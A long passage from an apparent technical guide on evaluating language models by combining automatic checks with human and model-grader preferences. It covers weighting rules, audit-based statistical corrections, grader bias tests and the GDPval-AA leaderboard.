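Choosing weights is harder when there are several qualities. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from decision theory that compares the importance of criteria two at a time. Suppose someone considers correctness three times as important as clarity, and clarity twice as important as brevity. Correctness should then be six times as important as brevity, which gives weights of 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If the same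 person calls correctness only twice as important as brevity, the three answers conflict, and the evaluator can ask again.

He and colleagues had model graders supply both the importance ratings and the scores. On pairs of answers with a known winner, this raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 69.8% to 75.4%, and blending the result with a single overall score raised it to 77.6%. Their best grader, Qwen3.5-35B, did not improve. Its overall score alone was right 87.4% of the time, slightly more often than any structured version. A set of weights can also be consistent but wrong, for example when someone consistently treats brevity as the most important quality.

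### Weighted sums in training

Developers who train models on both checks and preferences need a single number for each output, so they often use a weighted sum. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds three scores, each with a weight of one. The first comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict what people will prefer. The second measures factual accuracy, and the third measures how well the output follows instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. A model judges factual accuracy, so only the third score comes from automatic checks, and a model writes those checks for each task.

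In one test, each pair contained an answer that met every requirement and an answer that missed exactly one. The reward model alone picked the right answer 59.5% of the time, and combining it with GPT-4o mini as the checker raised this to 78.0%. On difficult pairs that tested factual accuracy, the reward model alone was right only 34.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the combination was right 60.2% of the time.

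The improvement came from the checking procedure, not just from adding a second opinion. When Peng and colleagues replaced both checkers with a plain score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on the instruction test fell from 75.5% to 58.8%. A model chose the checks for each task, and perfect choices would have raised accuracy on the factual test from 73.1% to 76.7%.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, wrote the criteria for each task before seeing any answers to it. A model wrote a rubric, and another model turned requirements such as word counts and forbidden phrases into small programs. Each answer then received three scores between 0 and 1: $s_r$ from the rubric, $s_c$ for the share of programs it passed, and $s_g$ for a model's overall impression. The reward was

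$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, each score counts for a third. An answer that fails one of two programs loses half a point on $s_c$, but an overall impression score five points higher out of ten offsets the loss.

The programs raised the average result on a general test of reward scores only slightly, from 84.7 to 85.1, but they raised accuracy on precise instructions more, from 68.3 to 71.0. Weng and colleagues also repeatedly ranked sets of 16 answers to 100 tasks with checkable requirements. The top answer passed every program 48.0% of the time without the programs' score and 69.5% of the time with it. Some increase was inevitable because the ranking now included the same programs. The more informative result is that an answer that failed at least one program still came first 30.5% of the time. Some sets may have had no answer that passed every program,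 but a weighted sum also lets a good impression outweigh a failure, which a gate would prevent.

To see whether graders liked the results, Weng and colleagues ran a blinded comparison of a small model before and after training on this reward. Four model graders judged 150 pairs in both orders, and three non-expert people judged the same pairs:

| Majority verdict | Trained model better | Tie | Untrained model better |
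|---|---|---|---|
| Model graders | 95 | 35 | 20 |
| Human graders | 76 | 61 | 13 |

People called many more ties, but when they picked a winner, both groups favoured the trained model almost equally often (83% and 85%). This is fair evidence that the training helped. It doesn't show whether the automatic checks contributed, because the trained model was compared with the untrained model, not with one trained without the checks. In a separate experiment that made that comparison, adding the checks raised the average score on three benchmarks from 47.8 to 49.9. Most of the gain came from the two benchmarks that use programs to check whether instructions were followed. The score on the writing benchmark rose by only 0.9.

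### Finding the weights from people's votes

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose weights could look for the ones that best predict what people prefer. Zhong and colleagues tried this with 31 models. They measured how often each model's code passed functional tests and how often it followed one added instruction, and combined the two:

$$\alpha \times \text{instructions followed} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{tests passed}$$

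They then varied $\alpha$ and compared the combined score with the models' coding ratings on Arena, which come from more than 800,000 votes. On everyday programming tasks, the combined score matched the ratings themselves best with 40% of the weight on instructions, and matched the order of the models best with 70%. Both combinations did better than either measure alone.

A combination could not have done worse, though, because the search included $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, which are the two measures on their own. Choosing the weight on half of the models and testing it on the other half would be more convincing. The difference between 40% and 70% also suggests that the data don't determine the weight precisely. The best weight probably depends on the kind of task as well. Instructions alone predicted the order of the models better than tests alone on everyday tasks, but tests alone did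 better on competition problems.

Both measures also miss some of what voters care about. On the everyday tasks, o4-mini passed more tests than GPT-5 (52.3% against 46.5%) and followed instructions slightly more often (84.8% against 82.9%). But voters rated GPT-5 39 points higher, enough to win about 56% of comparisons. No choice of $\alpha$ can rank GPT-5 above o4-mini, as voters did.

A more basic objection is that weights fitted to votes are useful for predicting popularity but are a poor guide to how much correctness should count. If voters rarely notice wrong totals, the weight that best predicts their votes will be low, however much a wrong total costs the firm that relies on the memo. This matters because evaluators add automatic checks largely to catch errors that graders overlook.

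### Comparing outputs with equal check results

Some evaluators want to know which system people prefer when both get the total right, or at least when neither does better on the check. The simplest way to find out is to keep only the pairs with equal check results. In the example, this leaves 70 pairs, and B wins 45 of them (64%). With so few pairs, the 95% interval is wide, from 53% to 76%.

Discarding the other 30 pairs also discards A's whole advantage in accuracy, and it can make a system look better when it fails more often. Suppose B had got the total wrong on 10 of the 25 tasks where both passed and graders preferred A. Those pairs would drop out, and B's record would improve from 45–25 to 45–15. Reports should therefore always show these preference figures next to the pass rates.

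With the Bradley–Terry model, the evaluator can answer a similar question without discarding any pairs. The evaluator adds a term $\beta d$ to the difference between the two systems' scores, as Arena does for length and formatting. Here $d$ is 1 if only the first system's output passes, −1 if only the second's passes, and 0 if their results are equal. When fitted to the 100 verdicts, the model gives B a score about 0.5 higher than A's, so B would win 62% of pairs with equal check results. The fitted $\beta$ is about 0.75, so being the only one to pass roughly doubles an output's odds of winning. This estimate is very uncertain because only 30 pairs had different check results, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from slightly below 1 to 4.6.

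This method assumes that a pass has the same effect on every task. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much graders rewarded a correct total, which may be more or less than they should have. Because the model separates that reward from the systems' scores, A's score includes no credit for being right more often.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, applied this kind of model to 2,038 votes on data analysis. Users uploaded a dataset and a question, received complete reports from two unnamed models, and chose the one they preferred. A program recorded nine features of each analysis. The model estimated how much each feature changed the odds of winning, after allowing for which models had produced the reports:

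| One standard deviation more | Odds of winning, feature tested alone | With all nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | × 1.51 | × 1.68 |
| Running time | × 1.83 | × 1.59 |
| Tables | × 1.68 | × 1.58 |
| Words | × 1.28 | × 0.81 |
| Pages | × 1.31 | × 0.73 |

The last two effects in the right-hand column could easily be zero. Extra words seem to have helped only because longer reports also tended to have more figures and tables. Similarly, longer running times presumably helped because slower analyses were more thorough in ways that the other eight features didn't capture. A term for a passed check can be misleading for the same reason. If the outputs that pass also tend to be better organised, its coefficient $\beta$ will include some of the effect of good organisation.

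None of the nine features measured whether an analysis was correct, so Sun and colleagues had three model graders judge 500 of the pairs. In 37 of these, the graders agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 15 of the 37 (41%), while the individual model graders chose it in 25 to 29. In one pair of medical-style "survival" analyses, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, while the model graders preferred the one that handled incomplete observations properly and didn't treat the absence of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

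The comparison with users favours the model graders, because the same graders decided which report was more correct. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also a contestant. With only 37 pairs, the true rate at which users pick the more correct report could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%. Even at 56%, users would often choose a good-looking report over a more correct one, so a separate correctness check would add information that their votes lack.

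### Counting the same fault twice

Graders in the cost memo example noticed some of the wrong totals. When only one system's output passed the check, they chose it in 19 of 30 pairs. The preference score of 60 to 40 therefore already includes some credit for correct totals, and a weighted sum of that score and the pass rate counts A's credit twice.

The amount of double counting depends on how attentive the graders are. In each row below, the outputs and the pass rates are the same, and only the graders' attention to the totals changes:

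| Graders notice a wrong total | Preference, A to B | Weight on the check above which A leads |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 36 to 64 | 74% |
| Sometimes, as in the example | 40 to 60 | 67% |
| Always | 45 to 55 | 50% |

For the first row, we assume that graders who never notice the totals prefer B as often as they do when check results are equal. If the check gets 60% of the weight, B wins with the first two groups of graders and A wins with the third. The same 60% weight therefore gives correctness a different amount of influence on the result depending on who is judging.

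This overlap is likely to be common. In DSArena, users gave "more accurate" as a reason for 48.5% of the 1,751 votes they explained. Adding an accuracy score to those votes would count accuracy twice, though the 37 conflicting pairs suggest that users don't weigh it very heavily when they vote.

A gate avoids the problem for the checks it contains, because graders' preferences matter only when both outputs have passed. With a weighted sum, the evaluator can ask graders for separate verdicts on accuracy and presentation, and combine only the presentation verdict with the check. Telling graders to ignore errors is riskier. When Zhao and colleagues told model graders to ignore citations and polish, the strictest instructions also stopped them from rewarding more complete answers.

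Rubrics can also count a fault twice. Weng and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to avoid overlapping criteria. For example, a rubric that has a criterion for the accuracy of dates, people and places usually shouldn't also have a general criterion that "the answer is accurate". But one fault can still lower their reward three times. An answer that exceeds its word limit fails the automatic word-count check, may lose marks on a rubric item about following constraints, and may make a worse overall impression.

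Double counting matters when the weight is supposed to express how important correctness is. It does no harm if the evaluator only wants a score that predicts a later outcome, such as sales, and fits the weights to that outcome.

### Showing graders the check results

Alternatively, graders can combine the check results with their own judgment. They see that B's memo failed the arithmetic check, open both outputs, and decide which is better overall. They can see whether the total is wrong by one dollar or by half, which a pass or fail doesn't show. They can also overrule a bad check, as when the program rejected "48,210 dollars", and spend their time on qualities the program doesn't measure instead of adding up the column again.

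The main drawback of showing graders the check results is that their verdicts no longer provide separate evidence about whether the check works. Graders who trust the program too much may never look at the memo that failed, and may miss an error in the memo that passed. The evaluator also can't estimate how much graders would have noticed on their own. The graders' verdict should then be the final result for that pair, because adding the pass rate afterwards would count the same failure twice.

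As a compromise, graders can be given a checklist of what to look for without being told what a program found. An early example is WildBench, a 2024 benchmark built from real conversations with chatbots, which gave a model grader a short list of questions for each task to consider before comparing two answers. It could also adjust verdicts using automatically measured length, by counting a pair as a tie when the grader only slightly preferred an answer that was much longer than the other. Graders are more likely to notice faults that are on a checklist, so if automatic checks cover the same faults, a checklist increases double counting in a weighted sum. Checklists are more useful for qualities that no program can score.

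An evaluator can get most of the benefits of both approaches by collecting two verdicts on a sample of pairs. Graders first judge without seeing the check results, so their first verdict is independent of the check. They then see the results and may change their verdict. The changes show how much graders care about the faults they missed. If a grader still prefers an output after seeing that it failed, the check may be wrong. In the cost memo example, the most informative pairs would be the 11 in which graders preferred the output with the wrong total to the one with the right total.

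### Choosing the rule in advance

The choice between these rules is a value judgement about how much a failure matters, and the evaluator should make it before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could easily choose a rule that favours a particular system. For example, a company selling A could truthfully advertise its higher pass rate or a weighted sum with 70% on the check, while a company selling B could use any of the other rules.

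The temptation is greater when the leads are small. On 100 tasks, the 95% interval is about −1 to 21 points for A's 10-point lead in pass rate, and about −8 to 28 points for B's 10-point lead under the gate. An evaluator who tries several rules on results this uncertain has several chances to find an apparent winner where there may be no real difference.

A written plan should list the checks in the gate and specify what happens when both outputs fail. For a weighted sum, it should include the weights, the scale of each score and the reason for the exchange rate. The people who will deal with the consequences of a failure should help set that rate, since they know whether a wrong total means an hour of corrections or a lost client. If the plan turns out to be unsuitable, the evaluator can still report the result of another rule, as long as readers can see which rule was planned first.

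Collecting more data wouldn't remove the need to choose a rule. If the same rates held over 10,000 memos, the intervals would be narrow and every lead in the example would be clear. But A would still be more accurate and graders would still prefer B, so the winner would still depend on the rule.

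## Using many model verdicts with a small sample of human ones

Every way of combining checks with preference needs verdicts, and human ones are expensive. An expert comparison in GDPval took over an hour, so 1,000 of them would take one person about six months. A model can judge 1,000 pairs quickly and cheaply, but with the biases described earlier. Evaluators often have people judge a small sample, confirm that a model usually agrees with their verdicts, and then rely on the model alone.

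A model grader can agree with people on most pairs and still give the wrong win rate, even when a grader with lower agreement gets it right. Suppose people prefer systems A and B equally often. If one grader matches them on 90% of pairs but every mismatch favours A, its verdicts give A a 60% win rate. If another matches them on only 80% but its mismatches are split evenly between A and B, its verdicts give the correct rate of 50%.

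Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found a similar problem with ratings. Workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. The study compared these ratings with those from 33 combinations of model and prompt. When a worker rated one response above another, 25 of the 33 combinations gave the same order at least 60% of the time. But their estimates of the share of usable responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with the workers' 61.1%. One combination using GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points higher than the workers did on average, yet it rated about 78% of them usable because so many of its scores were close to 7.

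### Correcting the models' average

A better approach is to use the human verdicts to correct the models' result. Models judge every pair, and people judge a random subset without seeing the models' verdicts. The evaluator calculates the average difference between human and model verdicts on the subset and adds it to the models' average over all pairs. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*.

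Suppose models judge 1,000 pairs and prefer A in 60%. People then audit 100 of the pairs, with these results:

| | Models prefer A | Models prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers A | 48 | 6 |
| Person prefers B | 13 | 33 |

On the audited pairs, models pick A 61% of the time and people pick it 54% of the time, a difference of −7 points. The corrected figure is 60 − 7 = 53%.

To see why this works, let $h_i$ be 1 if a person would prefer A on pair $i$ and 0 if B, and let $m_i$ be the model's verdict on the same scale. With $N$ pairs in total and a random subset $S$ of $n$ audited ones, the estimate is

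$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(h_i - m_i)$$

Every pair has the same chance, $n/N$, of being audited. Averaged over all the subsets that could have been drawn, the second term therefore equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n}{N}(h_i - m_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

Adding the first term cancels the models' average and leaves the human one. This works however accurate the models are, so even terrible grading makes the estimate only less precise, not biased.

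This correction requires the audited pairs to be a random sample. If people skip the longest outputs, or the evaluator audits only pairs that look interesting, the difference between human and model verdicts may not hold for the rest. The evaluator also shouldn't tune the grading prompt on the audited pairs, because that shrinks the difference on those pairs more than on the others. An audit of A against B can't correct a comparison of A with C, since a model grader may treat C differently, for example because C belongs to its own model family.

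The corrected figure is an estimate of how these human graders would have judged all 1,000 pairs. If they never open the spreadsheets, the errors this causes in their verdicts will carry over into the corrected figure.

### How much precision the models add

If we treat the two terms of the estimate as independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(m)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-m)}{n}}$$

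Models and people agreed on 81 of the 100 audited pairs, or about 80%. The variance of the difference is then 0.20 − 0.07², or about 0.195, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.24/1000 + 0.195/100}$, or 4.7 points. The 100 human verdicts alone would give a standard error of 5.0 points, so adding 1,000 model verdicts reduces it very little.

| Evidence | A's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 60% | 57% to 63% |
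| People alone | 54% | 44% to 64% |
| Corrected | 53% | 44% to 62% |

The models' interval is narrow because it doesn't account for their bias. The other two intervals show that the audit is too small to determine which system people prefer.

These calculations assume no ties, independent pairs (for example, one pair per task), and a sample large enough for a normal approximation. They also treat the two terms as independent, which is slightly wrong because the audited pairs are among the 1,000. Allowing for the overlap gives about 4.5 points instead of 4.7.

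Because the models are imperfect, the evaluator can get a more precise estimate by giving their verdicts less weight. The corrected figure can also be written as 54 + (60 − 61), which is the human result adjusted because the models favoured A slightly more often in the audited pairs than in the rest. The best weight for this adjustment is the covariance of the human and model verdicts divided by the variance of the model verdicts, here about 0.6. The estimate becomes 54 + 0.6 × (60 − 61) = 53.4%, with a standard error of about 4.1 points, which is as precise as about 148 human verdicts. Estimating the weight from the same 100 pairs introduces a small bias, which usually matters little.

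With the full adjustment, the models can even make the result worse. When A and B are close, this happens if models and people agree on less than about 75% of pairs. At 95% agreement, by contrast, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points, equivalent to more than 300 human verdicts. (The difference between models and people would then have to be smaller than in this example, because disagreement on 5% of pairs can't produce a gap of 7 points.)

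### Choosing the number of human verdicts

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a rule for planning an evaluation. Kim uses a *doubly robust* estimator, which statisticians developed for surveys and trials with missing data:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}(h_i - g_i)\right]$$

Here $g_i$ is a prediction of the human verdict based on the model's, $\delta_i$ is 1 if a person audited the pair and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the pair's chance of being audited. "Doubly robust" means the estimate is valid if either the predictions or the chances are right. The evaluator sets the chances, so they are right by design. When every pair has the same chance and $g_i$ is the model's verdict, the estimate is essentially the correction above.

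Suppose an evaluator wants the precision of $n^*$ human verdicts. Let $R^2$ be the squared correlation between the predictions and the human verdicts. Solving Kim's variance formula for the number of human verdicts needed gives

$$n = \frac{n^* N (1 - R^2)}{N - n^* R^2}$$

When $R^2$ is 0.7, an evaluator can match 200 human verdicts with 65 human verdicts and 2,000 model verdicts, or with 100 human verdicts and no more than 400 model verdicts. Extra model verdicts help less and less, because the number of human verdicts needed, $n$, can never fall below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here.

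An $R^2$ of 0.7 requires closer agreement than it may seem. If each system wins about half the time and mismatches are balanced, $R^2$ is $(2a - 1)^2$, where $a$ is the share of pairs on which models and people agree:

| Agreement | $R^2$ | Human verdicts needed to match 200, with 1,000 model verdicts | With unlimited model verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 174 | 168 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 138 | 128 |
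| 90% | 0.64 | 83 | 72 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 46 | 38 |

Disagreement among people limits $R^2$ too, since no model can predict which of two reasonable experts will judge a pair. At the verdict rates assumed earlier for GDPval, the experts' 70.8% agreement was about 0.4 after correction for chance. If we treat that figure as a correlation, a model that predicted exactly what share of experts would prefer each output would have an $R^2$ of about 0.4, and could reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by at most 40%. OpenAI's grader, at 65.7% agreement, would reduce it by about 9%.

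Lyu and Thompson's results are similarly discouraging. After calibration to the workers' scores, the models' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By Kim's rule, models could therefore replace at most 8.5% of the ratings, and Lyu and Thompson found only small gains in precision. This may be partly because only one worker rated each response, and a single rating is noisy. They also cite a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that a model grader no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

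The evaluator has to estimate $R^2$ from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, they will collect too few human verdicts. If the pilot estimate is 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the 65 human and 2,000 model verdicts are worth about 126 human ones instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value.

Some kinds of task may need more auditing than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between models and experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 (weighted kappa) across 21 aspects of a response. Suppose $R^2$ is 0.8 for half of 1,000 pairs and 0.3 for the other half. To match 200 human verdicts, an evaluator would have to audit at least 94 pairs, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, compared with about 101 if both halves were audited at the same rate. The saving is modest, and Kim finds that it reaches about 13% only when the two values are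 as far apart as 0.8 and 0.1. With unequal rates, the evaluator must divide each audited difference by that pair's chance of being audited, as the formula does, or the heavily audited tasks will count too much.

### Correcting with known error rates

Medical researchers have an older correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Applied to verdicts, *sensitivity* is the share of pairs where people prefer A on which the model does too, and *specificity* is the share where people prefer B on which the model does too. In the audit above, these are 48/54 = 89% and 33/46 = 72%. If people prefer A in a share $\theta$ of all pairs, the models' share $p$ should be

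$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.60 + 0.72 - 1}{0.89 + 0.72 - 1} \approx 52\%$$

This estimate is close to the earlier one, but its standard error is between 6 and 7 points, which is larger than the standard error from the human verdicts alone. Dividing by 0.61 magnifies every error in the numerator. If the models' verdicts were no better than chance, the denominator would be near zero, and the formula could return a win rate below 0% or above 100%.

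So the method makes little sense when people have audited a random sample of the same pairs. It is more useful when the evaluator has new pairs but no new human verdicts, because error rates from an earlier audit can still apply even if A now wins more or less often. This works only if the error rates themselves haven't changed. Suppose B's developer makes its answers plainer, and the models now pick B in only 60% of the pairs where people prefer it, down from 72%. If people prefer each system equally often, the models will pick A in 64% of pairs, and correcting with the old error rates will give 60% instead of 50%. A few dozen new human verdicts would be a sensible precaution.

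### Testing whether a model can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests whether a model does as well as the people it would replace, a stricter standard than a fixed agreement rate. Several people judge the same sample. The evaluator leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person's verdicts and the model's verdicts match those of the remaining people. The model passes if it does about as well as the person left out in at least half of these comparisons. Because the model is so much cheaper, the evaluator decides in advance how much worse it may be.

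In experiments with six models and ten datasets, models sometimes passed, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones. But the original test requires the same people to judge every item, which large projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human verdicts for each item, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether this lowers agreement among the verdicts by more than a small margin. About 100 items are often enough. Models pass in about half of the real cases tested, and whether they pass depends mainly on the task.

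A model can pass either test and still give the wrong win rate. Suppose each person disagrees with the majority on 15% of pairs, favouring A and B equally often. The model grader that matched people on 90% of pairs, with every mismatch favouring A, would predict the majority better than any of these people, but would give A a 60% win rate when A and B are evenly matched. A model can also pass because it shares the human graders' mistakes, or because the people agree so little that matching them is easy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects more broadly that evaluators adopted model graders before examining whether they are valid stand-ins for human judgement.

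These tests are most useful for choosing the model for the two-stage design, where the audit corrects a one-sided error that the tests would miss.

### When the grader doesn't know the answer

A model grader's agreement with experts can collapse on the tasks where evaluators most need help. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full answers, and added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and three annotators, the same professionals for the finance questions, marked each answer right or wrong. Five of the models then judged pairs containing one right and one wrong answer. The table shows their agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) for three of them:

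| Model grader | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

The models were much worse at judging answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves. Giving them an expert's answer to consult removed most of that gap. Asking a model to write its own reference answer first helped only when it knew the answer. Otherwise, it made no difference or made the model's judgments worse.

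The improvement may look larger than it is, because the people marking the answers had the same references, so they would tend to agree with a model that simply compared each answer with the reference. Krumdick and colleagues also left out the 14% of answers on which annotators reached no clear verdict. All of these models are old, and current ones would know more of the answers, though they would presumably struggle in the same way on questions they can't answer.

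The reference's accuracy mattered more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' overall kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people verified, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people edited to be wrong. Evaluators should therefore check a model's answers before using them as references. Krumdick and colleagues found faults in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the existing benchmark.

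Writing a reference answer can be a better use of limited expert time than judging a pair of outputs. Writing and checking each finance question and its answer took about an hour, roughly as long as one GDPval comparison. But the reference helps with every pair of outputs on that task, or 190 pairs if 20 systems are competing, while a verdict covers only one. Some human verdicts are still necessary to measure the remaining bias, and references are less useful for qualities such as clarity, where many different answers can be good.

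When reference answers are too expensive, the evaluator can have the model grader attempt each task and, where possible, check its answers with a program. Tasks the grader fails are good candidates for heavier auditing, because its verdicts on them will probably have a lower $R^2$.

### GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs GDPval-AA, which applies model grading on a large scale to the 220 public GDPval tasks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each system works on a task with a web browser and a programming environment, and submits files such as spreadsheets or slides. A model then compares two anonymous submissions for the same task, seeing documents both as text and as images. The grader for each comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis first spreads comparisons evenly across systems, then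 concentrates on systems with similar scores.

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866 ± 26, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 ± 25 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856 ± 27. These intervals describe how much the scores would vary with a different sample of model verdicts. They don't account for any difference between the judging models' preferences and experts' preferences.

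Artificial Analysis uses models from three developers as graders, which limits how much any one of them can favour its own family, though all three developers also have systems in the ranking. The scoring model allows for graders of different quality but, like the weighting methods described earlier, can't detect a preference that all three graders share.

Artificial Analysis doesn't report a comparison of these verdicts with experts' verdicts in its description of GDPval-AA. OpenAI's figures for its own grader are weak evidence here, because that grader was an older model and compared models' work with a professional's.

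Two sets of results indirectly suggest that model graders and human experts may differ. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 2 in June, it set human performance at 1000 points, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1818. On the chess scale, an 818-point lead means winning more than 99% of comparisons with the professionals. In OpenAI's updated 2026 results, experts judged that the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 180 points. Model graders may rate AI outputs much more favorably than experts do. The gap could also arise because the two figures describe different models working with different tools, or because a large lead on such a scale can depend on a chain of comparisons with weaker systems. Version 2.1 fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 instead of anchoring the scale to human performance.

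A small audit could distinguish between these explanations. Experts could compare Fable 5's work with the professionals' on 30 randomly chosen tasks, which would take a little over 30 hours. If the model wins more than 99% of the time, the professionals should win at most one or two of the 30. If its true rate is nearer 74%, they should win about eight. Checking the order of the top three systems would be much harder. A nine-point rating lead implies winning about 51% of comparisons, and a win rate estimated from 100 expert verdicts has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

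## Testing whether the evaluation measures the intended quality

An audit can bring a model grader's win rate into line with experts' verdicts, but it can't show that the experts reward the right things. To test that, an evaluator needs pairs whose correct verdict, including a tie, is known from something other than a grader's preference.

| Test | Where the right verdict comes from | What it can show | What it leaves open |
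|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | A stored correct answer | Whether graders prefer correct outputs | How they judge tasks without a correct answer |
| Planted differences | The evaluator has one output made better on purpose | Whether graders detect that difference | Whether real outputs differ in the same way |
| Identical outputs | Neither copy can be better | Whether graders invent differences | Whether they notice real ones |
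| Damaged outputs | The evaluator adds a fault to a copy | Whether graders notice that fault | Whether they notice other faults |
| Outside criteria | What later happened to the work | Whether verdicts predict something that matters | How much of the outcome depended on quality |

### Known answers

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested whether pairwise verdicts rank models by accuracy when the grader can't see the correct answers. The study used five benchmarks of questions with stored answers, and removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write their own answers. The main grader, a small open model from OpenAI called gpt-oss-20b, saw two answers to the same question and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. A Bradley–Terry fit then turned between 5,000 and 115,000 verdicts per benchmark into a ranking.

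| Benchmark | Models ranked | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 12 | 6.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 7.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 13 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 20.0% |

On every benchmark except SimpleQA, the grader's ranking of the models had a rank correlation with accuracy above 0.9. SimpleQA was much harder for the grader, which could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. It still put 44 of the 55 pairs of models in the right order, while a random ranking would get about half right. When it instead marked each answer right or wrong individually, it put 21 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 11.

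This advantage depends on the grader. OpenAI's o3, which could answer 59.3% of the SimpleQA questions, misordered about 9% of the pairs when it compared answers and 2% when it marked them directly. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the two methods worked about equally well for all three OpenAI graders. Among the four graders that knew fewer than 10% of the SimpleQA answers, comparison worked better for three and direct marking for one.

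One of those three, Microsoft's phi-4, did badly at direct marking because it marked most "I don't know" replies as incorrect, which penalised models that gave them. This mistake couldn't affect its comparisons, because Remeli and Hardt had removed every pair with an unattempted answer. That filter may therefore explain part of phi-4's advantage when comparing.

The rankings came out surprisingly well, given that both answers were right or both were wrong in almost 58% of the pairs. To see how this can happen, suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 60%, and their errors are independent. The answers are equally correct on 54% of questions, A alone is right on 28%, and B alone on 18%. If the grader picks the correct answer in 80% of the unequal pairs and picks at random in the rest, A wins 53% of all comparisons. The random picks move A's win rate towards 50%, but they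 don't favour either model, so A still ranks first.

A strong preference for B's style would reverse the ranking if it led B to win more than about 56% of the comparisons between equally correct answers. In the experiment, though, the grader mostly favoured the more accurate model in such comparisons. Rankings based only on those comparisons put about 16% of the pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 10% when all comparisons were included.

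Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to a fault they call *echo*. Some models keep writing after their final answer, repeating it or inventing new questions and answering those too. To test whether echo affects verdicts, the researchers took pairs of answers without it and added it to one answer by repeating the question and answer three times. Before the change, o3 chose answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when they added echo to A and rose to 81% when they added it to the other answer. In the 108 pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the effect was small and could easily be zero.

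None of GPT-4o's answers on BIG-Bench Hard had echo, while 98% of those from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B did. Penalising echo therefore helps rank these models by accuracy, even though repeating an answer doesn't make it less correct. A developer could probably remove most echo with a simple rule for when to stop, and the model would then rise in the ranking without answering any more questions correctly. Penalising echo also wouldn't help rank strong models that never echo.

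The experiment favoured pairwise judging in other ways. The instructions asked which answer was correct, whereas a voter on Arena can choose for any reason. The researchers also removed models until every remaining pair differed by at least one percentage point in accuracy. Relaxing this rule on GSM8K raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and lowered the rank correlation (this time Kendall's tau, which is based on the number of correctly ordered pairs) only from 0.85 to 0.82. But most pairs among 41 models are far apart in accuracy, so a high correlation across all pairs is weak evidence that the method can separate two close rivals.

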